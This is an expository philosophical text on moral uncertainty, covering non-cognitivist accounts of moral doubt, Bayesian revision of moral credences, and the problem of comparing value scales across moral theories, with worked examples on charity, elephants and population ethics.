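Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg object to definitions of this kind in ordinary decision theory. They argue that if a person's credences are whatever numbers make her a maximiser of expected value, then advising her to maximise it is empty. Riedener answers that the advice is to satisfy the axioms, which people often fail to do. He also accepts that a person can satisfy them and still be unreasonable. Someone whose judgements always favour doing as he pleases may be consistent, so we would have to criticise his credences on other grounds, such as the evidence for them.

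### If moral judgements are not beliefs

So far, we have assumed that a moral judgement is a belief, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists hold that it is something more like a desire. On the simplest version of their view, to judge that lying is wrong is to want people not to lie. Most non-cognitivists accept that moral doubt is real, but a credence is a degree of belief, so they need something else to take its place. For example, Beddor, in *Fallibility for Expressivists*, interprets the remark "lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as an expression of moral uncertainty, and asks what that uncertainty could be if moral language expresses desire-like attitudes.

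Michael Smith, from whom Weatherson took the charge of fetishism, argues that they cannot explain it. According to Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, a paper first published in 2002, a moral judgement can vary in three ways:

- Certitude is how confident the person is. She may be surer that torture is wrong than that eating meat is.
- Importance is how good or bad she takes the thing to be. She may be equally sure that lying and torture are wrong but think torture far worse.
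- Robustness is how well her confidence survives new information and reflection. Someone whose firm opinions change with the newspaper she reads has high certitude and low robustness.

A desire varies only in its strength and in how stable that strength is over time. Stability can represent robustness, which leaves strength to represent both certitude and importance. Strength cannot represent both, because a person may be nearly certain that a white lie is slightly wrong and merely suspect that eating meat is gravely wrong. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use expected choiceworthiness, since the formula multiplies certitude by importance and a non-cognitivist may have only one number for the two.

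One way to add structure is to treat a moral judgement as a desire to have a desire. The strength of the higher desire could then represent certitude, and the strength of the lower one importance. Smith finds this assignment arbitrary because the two roles could just as well be swapped. The proposal would also prevent hedging, because a strong desire to have a weak desire would always outweigh a weak desire to have a strong one. But a faint suspicion of a grave wrong should sometimes outweigh near-certainty about a trivial one.

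Two replies published together in 2003 use ordinary beliefs to explain certitude. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, suggests that when I wonder whether I ought to keep a promise, I wonder whether an improved version of myself, perhaps cleverer and fully informed, would want me to keep it. Certitude is my confidence that he would, and importance is how strongly he would want it. The view remains non-cognitivist because calling this person "improved" expresses my desire to follow him. Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, proposes much the same account with an ideal adviser.

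This works well for many everyday doubts, but MacAskill and colleagues object that it leaves out moral uncertainty in the strict sense. What a cleverer and better-informed Lenman would want is a question of psychology, and I could know the answer and still wonder whether he was right. Ridge acknowledges the gap but replies that it affects only a person's basic conception of the good, and he doubts that people ordinarily recognise degrees of confidence about that. Yet the second angler, who knows everything about the fish's pain and wonders whether it matters, has this kind of doubt.

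Ridge later tried to fill the gap by making certitude depend partly on how strongly a person wants to follow the adviser, relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues point out that a growing desire for ice cream would then make her less certain that murder is wrong. If the absolute strength of her desire to follow the adviser counted instead, a bout of depression could wipe out her moral convictions.

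Sepielli's solution uses two attitudes, being for and blaming, and no beliefs. To think that tax evasion is wrong is to be *for* blaming people who evade tax. Someone strongly for blaming them mildly is nearly certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong, while someone weakly for blaming them severely suspects that it is a serious one. This separates certainty from seriousness, but MacAskill and colleagues argue that how strongly someone favours blame is the wrong measure of certainty. A utilitarian may be certain that murder is wrong but oppose blaming murderers because she thinks blame does no good. Depression can also make someone less inclined to favour blaming anyone without making her less sure of what is wrong.

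Makins (2021), in *Attitudinal Ambivalence*, argues that desires already have enough structure to account for moral doubt. In the 1970s, psychologists began measuring the positive and negative sides of an attitude separately, which let them distinguish people who are torn from people who do not care. Makins proposes that moral doubt is ambivalence of this kind, and that it increases as the conflicting reasons become stronger and more evenly balanced. His example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who could not decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother. The student is certainly better described as torn than as 60 per cent confident.

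But a person can be torn without being unsure. A mother with one kidney to give and two sick children may be certain that their claims are equal and still agonize over the choice. We also have no reason to expect degrees of ambivalence to add up to 1, so they cannot serve as P(T) in the formula. Makins accepts that ambivalence calls for a different response from uncertainty and leaves open what that response should be.

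MacAskill and colleagues do not claim that a better account is impossible, but for now a convinced non-cognitivist has no clear way to apply the formula. Others may reasonably take Smith's argument as evidence against non-cognitivism, because it is more obvious that people have moral doubts than that moral judgements are desires.

### How a moral credence can change

When a person makes an observation E, Bayes' rule gives her new credence in a theory T:

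P(T | E) = P(E | T) × P(T) / P(E)

E makes the theory more probable if E was more likely under that theory than under its rivals. Suppose Dana has corrected her credences and now has 0.5 in utilitarianism and 0.5 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save five. She imagines a surgeon who could kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others, and she feels strongly that this would be wrong. If she thinks such feelings are right four times in five, the feeling had a probability of 0.2 if utilitarianism is true and 0.8 if it is false. Her credence in utilitarianism should then fall from 0.5 to 0.2. If she decides instead that her upbringing would have given her this feeling whichever theory was true, her credence should not change.

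The arithmetic is the same as for a medical test, but the "four times in five" comes from a very different source. A laboratory can compare a blood test with biopsies, whereas Dana has no independent access to the moral facts. She can only check her feeling against her other moral judgements and those of people she trusts, which are open to the same doubt. One example of moral evidence in Katzke's *Moral Uncertainty, Metaethics, and Natural Law* is the discovery that a philosopher one respects holds a theory. That evidence also depends on the philosopher's record of being right, which nobody has been able to check.

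Katzke's other example is the discovery that a theory has an unwelcome consequence. Bayes' rule fits this case badly, because the theory always had that consequence and a perfect logician would already have taken it into account. Like the mathematician who heard about the gap in Wiles's proof, Dana has learned something about how ideas are connected without observing anything new about the world.

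Sometimes the new idea is a theory Dana had never considered. Vallinder argues that this must be possible if moral thinking is a search for reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together. Dana cannot use Bayes' rule to decide how to respond, since she had no earlier credence in the theory to revise. If her credences in two old theories are 0.6 and 0.4 and she gives the new one 0.25, she might keep the old ones in proportion by reducing them to 0.45 and 0.3. But Bayes' rule did not require her to choose 0.25, and Vallinder concludes that rationality constrains such changes much less than it constrains ordinary updating.

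We may also revise our moral credences in response to the conclusions they lead to. If the woman in Riedener's example calculates that she should become a vegan but still feels sure that doing so would be worse, he thinks she must revise something, possibly her credence in the equal view. It would be absurd to lower our credence in rain because we would rather not carry an umbrella. In the moral case, the conclusion can itself be evidence, but only if it seems wrong to her, and someone who enjoys animal products may find it hard to tell whether the conclusion seems wrong or merely inconvenient.

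## Why is it hard to compare value scales across moral theories?

Even if the lottery winner's credences of 0.4 and 0.6 are reasonable, they do not determine where she should send the money. Giving to the charity scored 1,000 on the impartial theory and 40 on the family theory, while giving to her relatives scored 10 and 60. Suppose we divide both of the impartial theory's numbers by 100 and leave the family theory's numbers unchanged.

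| | Impartial theory (0.4) | Family theory (0.6) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria Consortium | 10 | 40 | 4 + 24 = 28 |
| Family | 0.1 | 60 | 0.04 + 36 = 36.04 |

The formula now favours her relatives. Yet the impartial theory is the same as before, because the unit of an interval scale is arbitrary. The result changes once the divisor passes 33, and neither theory gives a reason to divide by 1 rather than by 33 or 100.

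Moving the zero doesn't cause this problem. If we add 500 to both of the impartial theory's original numbers, the expected choiceworthiness of each option rises by 200 and the gap between them stays the same. The unit matters because, to use the formula, the winner must know how large a difference of 1 on one theory's scale is compared with a difference of 1 on the other's. This is an intertheoretic comparison, and philosophers call the difficulty of justifying one the problem of intertheoretic comparisons.

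Shrinking a theory's unit has the same effect on choices as losing confidence in the theory. A winner who has a credence of 0.4 in the impartial theory and divides its numbers by 100 will make the same choices as someone who keeps the original numbers but has a credence of only 1/151, or about 0.7 per cent. Her credence therefore does little to constrain her choices if she is also free to pick the unit.

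Some verdicts depend much less on how the scales compare. Jane can reject the foie gras without any comparison, because the risotto is at least as good on both of her views. Susan, the doctor with one vial, should still split the drug if we divide the numbers on the view that favours Charlotte by anything up to 48, or multiply them by anything up to 24. A very rough comparison would be enough for her, but a thorough sceptic denies that even a rough one is possible.

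### Different quantities and open units

Makins separates two difficulties. One, which he calls the Reference Problem, is that the theories may measure different things. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* gives the example of a theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Neither theory provides an exchange rate between happiness and virtue, because each gives one of them no value. Averaging their values would be like averaging 9 inches with 14 degrees Celsius. Riedener asks how the value of a bottle of Château Mouton Rothschild, if only welfare matters, compares with the value of a picture, if only beauty matters. The wine might match a sketch by Paul Klee, a child's mediocre painting or a Leonardo, and it is hard to know how to begin choosing among these.

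The other difficulty, the Scale Problem, remains even when the theories concern the same thing. Suppose a hospital administrator is certain that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, but she doesn't know whether it matters twice as much or ten times as much. The tenfold view could mean that worse-off patients matter more than they do on the twofold view, or that better-off patients matter less. She would rank treatments the same way on either reading, so she can't use her opinions about treatments to determine which is correct.

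Both difficulties arise for total and average utilitarianism. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's happiness, while average utilitarianism ranks them by happiness per person. The philosopher John Broome, whom Riedener quotes, compares averaging the values the two theories assign to averaging a distance in kilometres with a speed in kilometres per hour. He thinks most theories of value are incomparable in this way.

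Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness, which now stands at x. Total happiness would rise from 6 billion x to 12 billion x, a gain of 6 billion x, while average happiness would fall by only half of x. If we put these figures straight into the formula anyway, it favours the policy unless the agent's credence in total utilitarianism is below about one in 12 billion, a result Hedden finds crazy.

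An obvious repair is to multiply the averages by some large number. The loss on average utilitarianism then becomes 3 billion x if we use the present population of 6 billion, or 12 billion x if we use the later population of 24 billion. At even credences, the policy is better with the first multiplier and worse with the second, and it is hard to see why we should prefer one population to the other.

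Whatever multiplier we choose, a large enough increase in population will outweigh a given fall in average happiness, and a small enough one will not. Hedden objects that any tipping point will be arbitrary. If average happiness halves and we have equal credence in each theory, the tipping point is a population of 18 billion with the first multiplier and 36 billion with the second.

### The sceptics

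Several philosophers have concluded that there is no correct rate for converting one moral theory's units of value into another's. Riedener quotes two of the earliest, Hudson and Gracely. Hudson imagines an agent who is unsure whether pleasure or self-realisation is the only good, and he measures the first in "hedons" and the second in "reals". He argues that she must regard the two units as incomparable because she is certain that one of the two goods is worthless.

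This is a poor reason. A woman with one ticket that pays £10 if a coin lands heads and another that pays £20 if it lands tails also knows that one of them is worthless, yet she can say which she would rather keep. She can compare them because both pay in pounds. Hedons and reals are hard to compare because they have no common unit.

Gracely compares total utilitarianism with a person-affecting version, on which it is no loss if people who might have existed never do. He can't see how anyone could say whether a small loss on the person-affecting view is more or less important than a large loss of possible lives on the total view, since he thinks there is "no abstract scale of 'wrongness'" beyond the ranking within each theory.

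Hedden's conclusion is more guarded. Someone who already had many judgements about what people ought to do in various states of moral doubt could work out a rate from them and use it to reach further judgements. He sees no principled way to set the rate without them, so the formula could not advise someone who had no such judgements to start with.

However, his population example also gives his opponents some support. If no rate were any better than another, it would not be crazy to use a formula that ignores average utilitarianism unless the agent is almost certain of it. Most people who find this crazy presumably have at least a vague opinion about how the two scales compare. A sceptic could reply that they merely dislike a formula that is supposed to weigh two theories but in practice weighs only one. But it would be odd to complain that a theory has too little influence without any idea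 of how much it should have.

Riedener divides the sceptical challenge into three questions: what a comparison across theories would mean, which comparisons are true, and what makes them true. He uses imagined judgements about Maria's death to answer the first, but accepts that this only postpones the other two. A person can understand what it means for her death to be equally bad on two theories and still wonder why it should be equally bad on both rather than twice as bad on one.

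### Comparing theories and comparing people

Economists have long faced the same problem when comparing utility between people. Suppose a new bus route would benefit Priya and inconvenience Tom. Each of them has a utility scale with its own arbitrary unit, so we can't subtract Tom's loss from Priya's gain. Their preferences alone don't give meaning to the claim that she gains more than he loses. If we still believe that some people gain more than others lose, perhaps we should also accept comparisons between moral theories.

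Comparing moral theories differs from comparing people in the evidence available. When two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly, sweat as much and show similar neural activity, Hedden thinks it plausible to treat them as suffering about equally. Their shared biology provides evidence beyond their preferences. He doubts that anything could provide such evidence for moral theories.

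Sepielli has suggested that blame might give us a way to compare value scales across theories. If two theories recommend the same degree of blame for an act, we could assume that the reasons against it are equally strong on both. Hedden objects that theories can differ about blame for unrelated reasons. For example, nobody should ever be blamed on one theory, because blame would require a kind of free will that people lack, while on another the right amount of blame depends only on the good that blaming would do. Lying could be equally wrong on both theories but deserve very different amounts of blame.

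Another difference is that Priya's gain and Tom's loss are both real, however hard they are to measure, whereas at most one of two rival theories is true. Suppose that only pleasure is valuable. Riedener wonders why there would then be any fact about how valuable beauty would have been if it had been valuable. Someone who is confident about comparing people can reasonably be much less confident about comparing theories.

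### Two elephants and a human

An arbitrary unit is easy to spot when the theories concern hedons and reals. It is much harder to spot in a calculation about animals. Brian Tomasik, who writes about animal suffering on the website Reducing Suffering, imagines that two elephants and a human are about to suffer some temporary pain. One button will spare the human and another will spare both elephants, but we can press only one of them. We think it equally likely that an elephant counts as much as a human and that it counts a quarter as much, because its brain has fewer neurons. (The neuron count behind the quarter was out of date, but the puzzle does not depend on it.)

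If we measure value in human units, two elephants are worth two humans on the first view and half a human on the second. The average is 1.25 humans, which is more than one, so we should spare the elephants. If we measure value in elephant units, a human is worth one elephant on the first view and four on the second. The average is 2.5 elephants, which is more than two, so we should spare the human.

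| | Elephant counts fully (0.5) | Elephant counts a quarter (0.5) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human units: one human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human units: two elephants | 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Elephant units: one human | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Elephant units: two elephants | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An old puzzle about money has the same structure. One of two envelopes contains twice as much as the other, and you pick one at random. You reason that the other envelope is equally likely to contain half as much as yours or twice as much, which averages 1.25 times as much, so you should swap. But after swapping, you could use the same reasoning to justify swapping back. The mistake is to treat the amount in your envelope as the same in both cases. If the envelopes contain £10 and £20, you gain £10 by swapping when you hold the smaller sum and lose £10 when you hold the larger, so on average you gain nothing.

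The unit also changes in the elephant case. The first calculation sets the value of sparing a human at 1 on both views, and the second sets the value of sparing an elephant at 1 on both. We get from the first to the second by multiplying every number on the quarter view by 4, just as we divided the lottery winner's numbers by 100. The verdict changes when the multiplier passes 2.

We can avoid the two-envelopes problem by counting in pounds. Tomasik shows that we can also avoid it when comparing elephants with humans, provided that our doubt is about facts. Suppose we are certain that happiness is what matters and that it consists in the number of neurons firing per second in certain parts of the brain. We can create either one happy human or two happy elephants for a minute. We have measured the human's happiness at 1, but we are still studying elephants and think the happiness of two would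 total either 0.5 or 2, with equal probability. The expected values are 1 for the human and 1.25 for the elephants, so we should create the elephants.

We could still do this sum in elephant units if we accounted for the difference in an elephant's value between the two cases. The human is worth either four elephants at 0.25 each or one elephant at 1, and both come to 1. As a treatment of factual doubt, the calculation in the table was wrong because it added one elephant to four elephants as if all five were worth the same.

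If our doubt is moral, counting neurons can't resolve it. Two people could agree on all the facts about neurons in both species and still disagree about whether the quarter view makes elephants matter less or humans matter more. Tomasik considers this version of the problem unsolvable.

He gives another example in which even the sign of the expected value depends on the choice of unit. Jim has a fairly painless childhood, develops cancer at 23 and suffers for months before he dies. On traditional utilitarianism, the happiness in his life outweighs the suffering by ten to one. On a negative version, which gives suffering extra weight, the suffering outweighs the happiness by ten to one. If his happiness counts for +10 on both theories, his suffering counts for −1 on the first and −100 on the second, and with equal credence in each theory, his life has an expected value of −40.5. If instead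 his suffering counts for −1 on both, his happiness counts for +10 on the first and +0.1 on the second, and the expected value is +4.05. Both sets of numbers represent each theory equally well.

Anyone who averages the moral weights of animals makes a choice of this kind, perhaps without noticing. Someone who thinks it equally likely that a chicken counts for two thirds or one tenth as much as a human may conclude that it counts for 0.38 of a human on average. But on the same views, a human is worth either 1.5 or 10 chickens. The average is 5.75 chickens, which would make a chicken worth only 0.17 of a human.

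This weakens one of the arguments for a single rule. Defenders of the formula used Sophie, who can't tell whether her doubt about chickens concerns facts or values, to argue that which kind it is should not affect what she does. But she may average in human units if her doubt is about how much chickens feel, whereas she needs a further reason to use those units if it is about how much their feelings matter. Unless something also fixes the unit for moral doubt, she has to know which kind of doubt she has before she can calculate the average.

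### Is doubt about facts any different?

Defenders of a single rule can answer that uncertainty about facts has the same problem and that we have got used to ignoring it, which is partly true.

Suppose a farmer thinks the chance of a drought this summer is 0.2. Her cattle would go hungry in a drought, so an extra pound would be worth four times as much to her then as in a normal summer. She is indifferent between getting £100 if there is a drought and £100 if there isn't, because 0.2 × 4 and 0.8 × 1 are both 0.8. Her neighbour keeps no cattle, values a pound equally in any weather and thinks a drought is as likely as not. He is indifferent too, because 0.5 × 1 is the same in both cases. If each of them values money in proportion to its amount, the expected value she gives any bet on the drought is 1.6 times the value he gives it. They will therefore agree about every such bet, and nobody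 could tell from their bets that they disagree about the weather.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, sets out the general reason. Let p(s) be a person's probability for each possible state of the world s, let f(s) be what she gets from option f in that state, and let u be her utility function. Now take any other set of probabilities q, so long as neither set contains a zero. Then:

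Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s))

The right-hand side is also an expected utility, with probabilities q and the old utilities multiplied in each state by p(s)/q(s). Every option has the same score on both sides, so both fit the same choices. We can therefore infer from the choices only the product of a state's probability and its scale of utility.

Savage's derivation of probabilities from preferences only partly avoids this problem. His axioms rule out some ways in which the value of a prize might depend on the state. For example, a person who prefers one prize to another must prefer it in every state. But the farmer satisfies that condition, since she prefers more money to less in any weather. To extract a single set of probabilities, we must also assume that a given prize has the same utility in every state. Baccelli points out that nobody can test this assumption by observing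 choices.

The probabilities we infer from someone's preferences can even depend on which prize we assume has the same value in every outcome. We can adapt Baccelli's two-currency example to an election in which a crown will be worth $1 if the government wins and $2 if the opposition wins. Ines is indifferent between $100 if the government wins and $100 if the opposition wins. If we assume that a dollar has the same value to her whoever wins, her credence in a government victory is 1/2. But she is also indifferent between 100 crowns if the government wins and 50 crowns if the opposition wins, because each is worth $100. If we assume instead that a crown has the same value to her whoever wins, her credence in a government victory is 1/3. Dollars and crowns here correspond to humans and elephants.

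Doubt about facts has this problem too in principle, but in practice we have several ways round it. We can ask the farmer how likely she thinks a drought is. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that two accounts of a person's probabilities and utilities can fit the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent, in which case the farmer and her neighbour really do have different opinions. We can also describe the prizes more fully. A pound is worth more to the farmer in a drought because of what she can buy with it. If we treat the prize as a meal for a hungry cow instead of money, we have much less reason to think its value depends on the weather.

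Fuller descriptions do not help when the "states" are moral theories. Even if we described an hour of happiness in full physical detail, it would still be valuable on one theory and worthless on the other. If we assumed that every prize had the same value on every theory, we would rule out moral doubt. We could instead hold one prize's value constant across theories and let the others vary, but the result would depend on which prize we chose. Holding a human's pain constant favoured the elephants, while holding an elephant's pain constant favoured the human.

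Riedener makes a related point about an example from the philosopher Christian Tarsney. A woman can press a button that will either save five people or kill ten, and she is certain that only pleasure has value. She assumes that pleasure is worth the same whatever the button does. She has good reason to, because if a pleasure's value depends only on its intensity and duration, the button's wiring can't affect it. Now suppose she begins to suspect that beauty is valuable too. Her reason about the button doesn't show that pleasure would be worth just as much if beauty were also valuable, though it may be natural to think so. She can use her theory of pleasure to compare one pleasure with another, but not to compare the value of pleasure on that theory with its value on a different one.

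The decision theorist Richard Bradley is suspicious of all such comparisons, including factual ones. He thinks we can compare two things under the same supposition, but not when each is considered under a different supposition. Makins replies with one of Bradley's own examples, in which a trip to the beach is desirable if the day is sunny but not if it is rainy. This seems to be the kind of comparison Bradley rules out, and it makes sense. But it compares the desires of one person, who can imagine both kinds of day and say how much she would want to go. The impartial theory and the family theory have no such person in common unless we bring in the lottery winner's own desires, as Makins proposes.

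Avoiding talk of theories does not remove the problem either. Jennifer Rose Carr suggests that an agent could divide her credence among hypotheses about value that are not whole theories, and so avoid comparing one theory with another. Aboodi (2022) objects in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* that she would still have to justify her comparisons of value, because the need to do so does not come from theories as such. For example, someone who is unsure whether an elephant counts fully or a quarter as much has not mentioned a theory, but she still has to decide whose pain to hold constant across the two hypotheses.

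## What could fix an exchange rate between two theories?

To decide between the elephants and the human, we had to hold something constant across the two views, and the answer depended on what we chose. A good reason to choose one thing over another would fix the exchange rate between the views. The most natural candidate to hold constant is whatever the agent has no doubts about.

### Common ground

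In *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, Tarsney imagines Clara, who is certain that she should bring about as much good as she can and that pleasure is good, but unsure whether beauty is also good in itself. He argues that since she has no doubts about pleasure, she can treat a given amount of it as equally valuable on both theories. She can then use the theory on which both things are good to work out how much pleasure a given amount of beauty is worth.

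Suppose Clara has to decide how her town should spend a bequest, and welfare takes the place of pleasure. A clinic would produce 10 units of welfare. A park would produce 6 units of welfare and 7 of beauty. A unit of beauty is the amount that would be worth one unit of welfare if beauty has value. Let q be Clara's credence that beauty has value.

| | Only welfare matters (1 − q) | Welfare and beauty matter (q) | Expected choiceworthiness |
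|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Park | 6 | 13 | 6 + 7q |

The formula favours the park if 6 + 7q is more than 10, so q must be above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. If q is 55 per cent, Clara thinks the park is probably better, but the formula still favours the clinic, because choosing the park would lose 4 units if beauty is worthless and gain only 3 if it isn't. She can also reject a proposal to divide the numbers in the first column by 100, because that would make welfare worth a hundredth as much if beauty is worthless as it is if beauty has value, and she has no reason to believe that.

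The method still works if Clara takes seriously many theories on which beauty is worth different amounts. A third theory can also link two that have nothing in common, such as one on which only pleasure is good and one on which only knowledge is good. If Clara has some credence in a theory on which both are good, she can use its exchange rate between them. If she takes several such theories seriously, their rates have to agree.

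Katzke objects that two theories may only appear to overlap. MacAskill and Ord compared utilitarianism with a version on which everybody's welfare counts except Richard Nixon's, and thought it obvious that the two theories agree about the value of Barack Obama's welfare. Katzke replies that the theories rest on different principles. On one the only good is welfare, and on the other it is "non-Nixonian" welfare, so we can't assume that Obama's welfare has the same value on both. This might be a fair point about two theories in the abstract, but we are trying to represent a person's doubts, and someone who doubts only whether Nixon's welfare counts has no doubts about Obama's.

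Tarsney accepts that some people who are unsure which things are good are also unsure what sort of thing value is. Clara might think that pleasure is the only good if moral truths are independent of us, but that beauty and friendship are also good if morality depends only on what we happen to care about. If she doesn't know which account of morality is right, she has no reason to assume that pleasure is worth the same in both cases.

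Sepielli once proposed a more ambitious rule. We find a set of options whose differences in value have the same ratios on both theories, and assume that those differences are equally large on both. According to Tarsney, Sepielli dropped the idea after MacAskill pointed out that two theories can have several such sets, which give conflicting rates. Such conflicts arise easily. In the elephant example, sparing two humans is twice as good as sparing one on both views, which suggests that a human's pain is equally bad on both. But sparing two elephants is also twice as good as sparing one on both views, which suggests a rate that differs from the first by a factor of four.

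Tarsney thinks the reasons behind a theory can often break such a tie. Suppose Simone is torn between utilitarianism and a theory on which benefits count double for people who do not have enough. If they count double because deprivation is bad over and above the unhappiness it brings, then poor people matter more than they do on utilitarianism and everyone else matters just as much. If they count double because people who have enough can no longer demand as much from others, then those people matter less than they do on utilitarianism and poor people matter the same. If Simone knows of no such reason, she can still assume the right comparison lies between these two.

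That is often enough. Suppose Simone's credences are equal, and she can give 10 units of welfare to a poor person or a larger benefit to someone comfortable. If poor people matter more, giving the larger benefit is better only if it exceeds 15 units. If comfortable people matter less, it must exceed about 13.3. She can therefore decide every case except those in which the larger benefit is between about 13.3 and 15 units.

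Utilitarian and Kantian theories may have nothing in common that we could hold constant to compare them. For a Kantian, killing an innocent person is wrong because it violates the respect we owe him, not because it reduces the total of something that a utilitarian also values. Tarsney concedes that groups of comparable theories may be "few, small, and far between". Yet some comparisons between theories that don't share a group seem obvious. In his example, killing an innocent person is surely more wrong on a Kantian theory than preventing $1,000 of damage to a rich man's car is right on a utilitarian one. An appeal to common ground cannot explain why that comparison seems obvious.

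For theories with no common ground, Tarsney tentatively suggests that an agent might average within each group of comparable theories and then follow the group she finds most likely. Riedener finds this kind of fallback ad hoc, since the stakes would matter among related theories but not among unrelated ones. But Tarsney's main point does not depend on the fallback. A woman who cannot weigh her duty to her country against her duty to a sick relative can still compare two investments by their expected returns. Similarly, even if nobody can weigh Kant against utilitarianism, Clara can still choose between the clinic and the park.

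### Amplified theories

A universal scale would also fix an exchange rate between Kantianism and utilitarianism. On this proposal, one scale of choiceworthiness exists independently of any moral theory, and every theory places options on it. Makins attributes the proposal to the philosopher Jacob Ross, to Sepielli, and to MacAskill and colleagues, and points out that its defenders need to explain what the scale measures and why we should believe it exists.

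In a passage that Katzke quotes, MacAskill and colleagues compare choiceworthiness to physical quantities such as mass. Perhaps each object has a definite mass, which explains why one is twice as heavy as another, or perhaps mass consists only of such ratios. If objects have definite masses, everything in the universe could have been twice as heavy with every ratio unchanged. Likewise, if options have definite amounts of choiceworthiness, two moral theories could agree about every option and gamble even though twice as much is at stake on one of them. Philosophers call the higher-stakes theory an amplified version of the other.

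Katzke argues that such a scale cannot exist if moral truths are independent of us, because the only scale of value would be the true theory's, and any further scale would itself be the true theory. But Katzke confuses a scale with the things we measure on it. Two physicists can disagree about the mass of the Moon while both measuring it in kilograms, and the unit they share does not determine who is right.

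A harder question is what could count as evidence for an amplified theory. If we were certain of a theory's rankings, it would make no difference whether the theory was amplified. But suppose the lottery winner divides her credence in the impartial theory, giving 99 per cent of it to an ordinary version and 1 per cent to a version that favours the same acts but puts a thousand times as much at stake. The average stakes are then 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000, or about 11 times the ordinary ones. She should therefore give the impartial theory about 11 times as much weight against the family theory as she would if she were sure of the ordinary version.

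She will struggle to find evidence that could raise or lower that credence. Her intuitions about cases can't help, because the two versions give the same verdict in every case, including gambles.

Ross suggested that the evidence might concern feelings, since two theories with the same rankings could still differ about how disappointed we should be when things go badly. Riedener describes a keyed-up theory of pleasure, on which we ought to be extremely disappointed if we cause someone a hangnail, and a calmed-down theory, on which we ought to be only mildly disenchanted by mass torture. He imagines two people who feel as these theories require. They care about the same things in the same proportions, but one feels everything more strongly. Riedener seems right that neither is mistaken and that they differ only in temperament.

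Yet we can't dismiss amplified theories altogether, because one reading of the quarter view of elephants is an amplified version of the other. The two readings agree about every choice, but four times as much is at stake on the one that makes humans matter more. There can be evidence for that reading too, such as an argument that human lives contain some good that elephants' lives lack. The argument would show how the quarter view compares with the view on which elephants count fully, not that more is at stake in some absolute sense, so we don't need a universal scale to make sense of it. Without some such argument, it is hard to see why anyone should give an amplified theory any particular credence.

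### Averaging without theories

Carr's way of leaving theories out is to average over how choiceworthy an option might really be. The agent assigns a credence to each possible value v and calculates:

EC(A) = Σ P(the true choiceworthiness of A is v) × v

If every v has the same unit, no conversion is needed, but establishing a common unit is difficult. Aboodi describes a man called Extani, who cannot decide whether to eat fish because he trusts both Peter Singer and the early twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross, and assumes that they would disagree. Extani then finds a blog post in which Singer sets out a function to maximise in such cases, and an old manuscript in which Ross sets out a different one. He now has two sets of numbers and need not think about theories. But he is no better off, because he has no idea how a unit of Singer's function compares with a unit of Ross's.

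Aboodi thinks that Carr's method can work for a woman he calls Inti, whose doubts come from her own conflicting intuitions. It seems to her that animal suffering is negligible beside human concerns, but she suspects this intuition of prejudice. Over lunch, she works through the two possibilities:

- If the intuition is sound, eating the fish is better than a neutral act, such as leaning slightly to the left, and going without is worse. She gives the neutral act a value of 0, eating a value of 1 and going without a value of −1.
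- If the intuition is a prejudice, the fish's suffering matters as much as a human's would. Her disappointment at missing a meal she craves is just as bad as before, so going without is still −1. Measured against that, eating is −6.

Inti thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Eating has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6), or −2.5, and going without has an expected value of −1, so she should send the fish back.

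Inti can do this calculation because she judged that her disappointment is equally bad either way. If she divided the second pair of numbers by anything more than 2.5, she should eat the fish. Her judgment gives the two possibilities common ground, and as Aboodi points out, she would have been just as entitled to it if she had called them theories. The source of her doubts matters because she built both hypotheses herself and can check what she held constant, whereas Extani got his from two authorities who never agreed on a unit. People who form their moral opinions by reading philosophers have Extani's problem.

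### A theorem modelled on Harsanyi's

Inti settled the exchange rate first and then worked out what to do, whereas Riedener reverses the order. For him, saying that a difference in value on one theory equals a difference on another just means that the two count equally when a person weighs prospects under moral uncertainty, as in his example of Maria's death.

His argument follows one that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about individuals and society. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society prefers one option to another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. He proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Riedener puts moral theories in the place of people and the morally uncertain agent's overall ranking in the place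 of society's. The proof takes three steps:

- The overall ranking covers prospects that specify both an outcome and which theory is true. If it satisfies the axioms, some utility function U(T, x) represents it, where T is a theory and x an outcome.
- Harsanyi's last assumption, known as the Pareto condition, now applies to theories instead of people. So if two options differ only in what happens if T is true, they must have the same order overall as they have on T.
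- With T held fixed, U(T, x) therefore represents T's own ranking. If that ranking also satisfies the axioms, only its zero and unit are open, so U(T, x) must equal k × CW(x, T) + c, where k is positive and both k and c may vary from theory to theory.

When the agent averages over theories, the constants c add the same amount to every option and make no difference. She therefore ranks options by this sum, writing k(T) for the value of k that belongs to T:

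Σ P(T) × k(T) × CW(A, T)

The numbers k(T) are the exchange rates. Anyone whose judgements meet the conditions must have such rates, even if she has never thought about them.

Sepielli objected that this approach assumes what it should prove, that we ought to maximise expected choiceworthiness. Riedener replies that this conclusion follows almost entirely from the axioms and the Pareto condition. He adds only a choice of wording, describing k(T) as the size of the theory's stakes rather than as extra weight given to the theory for some other reason. The conditions also rule out My Favourite Theory. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which two options are equally good and 0.4 in a theory on which one of them is better. My Favourite Theory treats the options as tied, which violates the Pareto condition.

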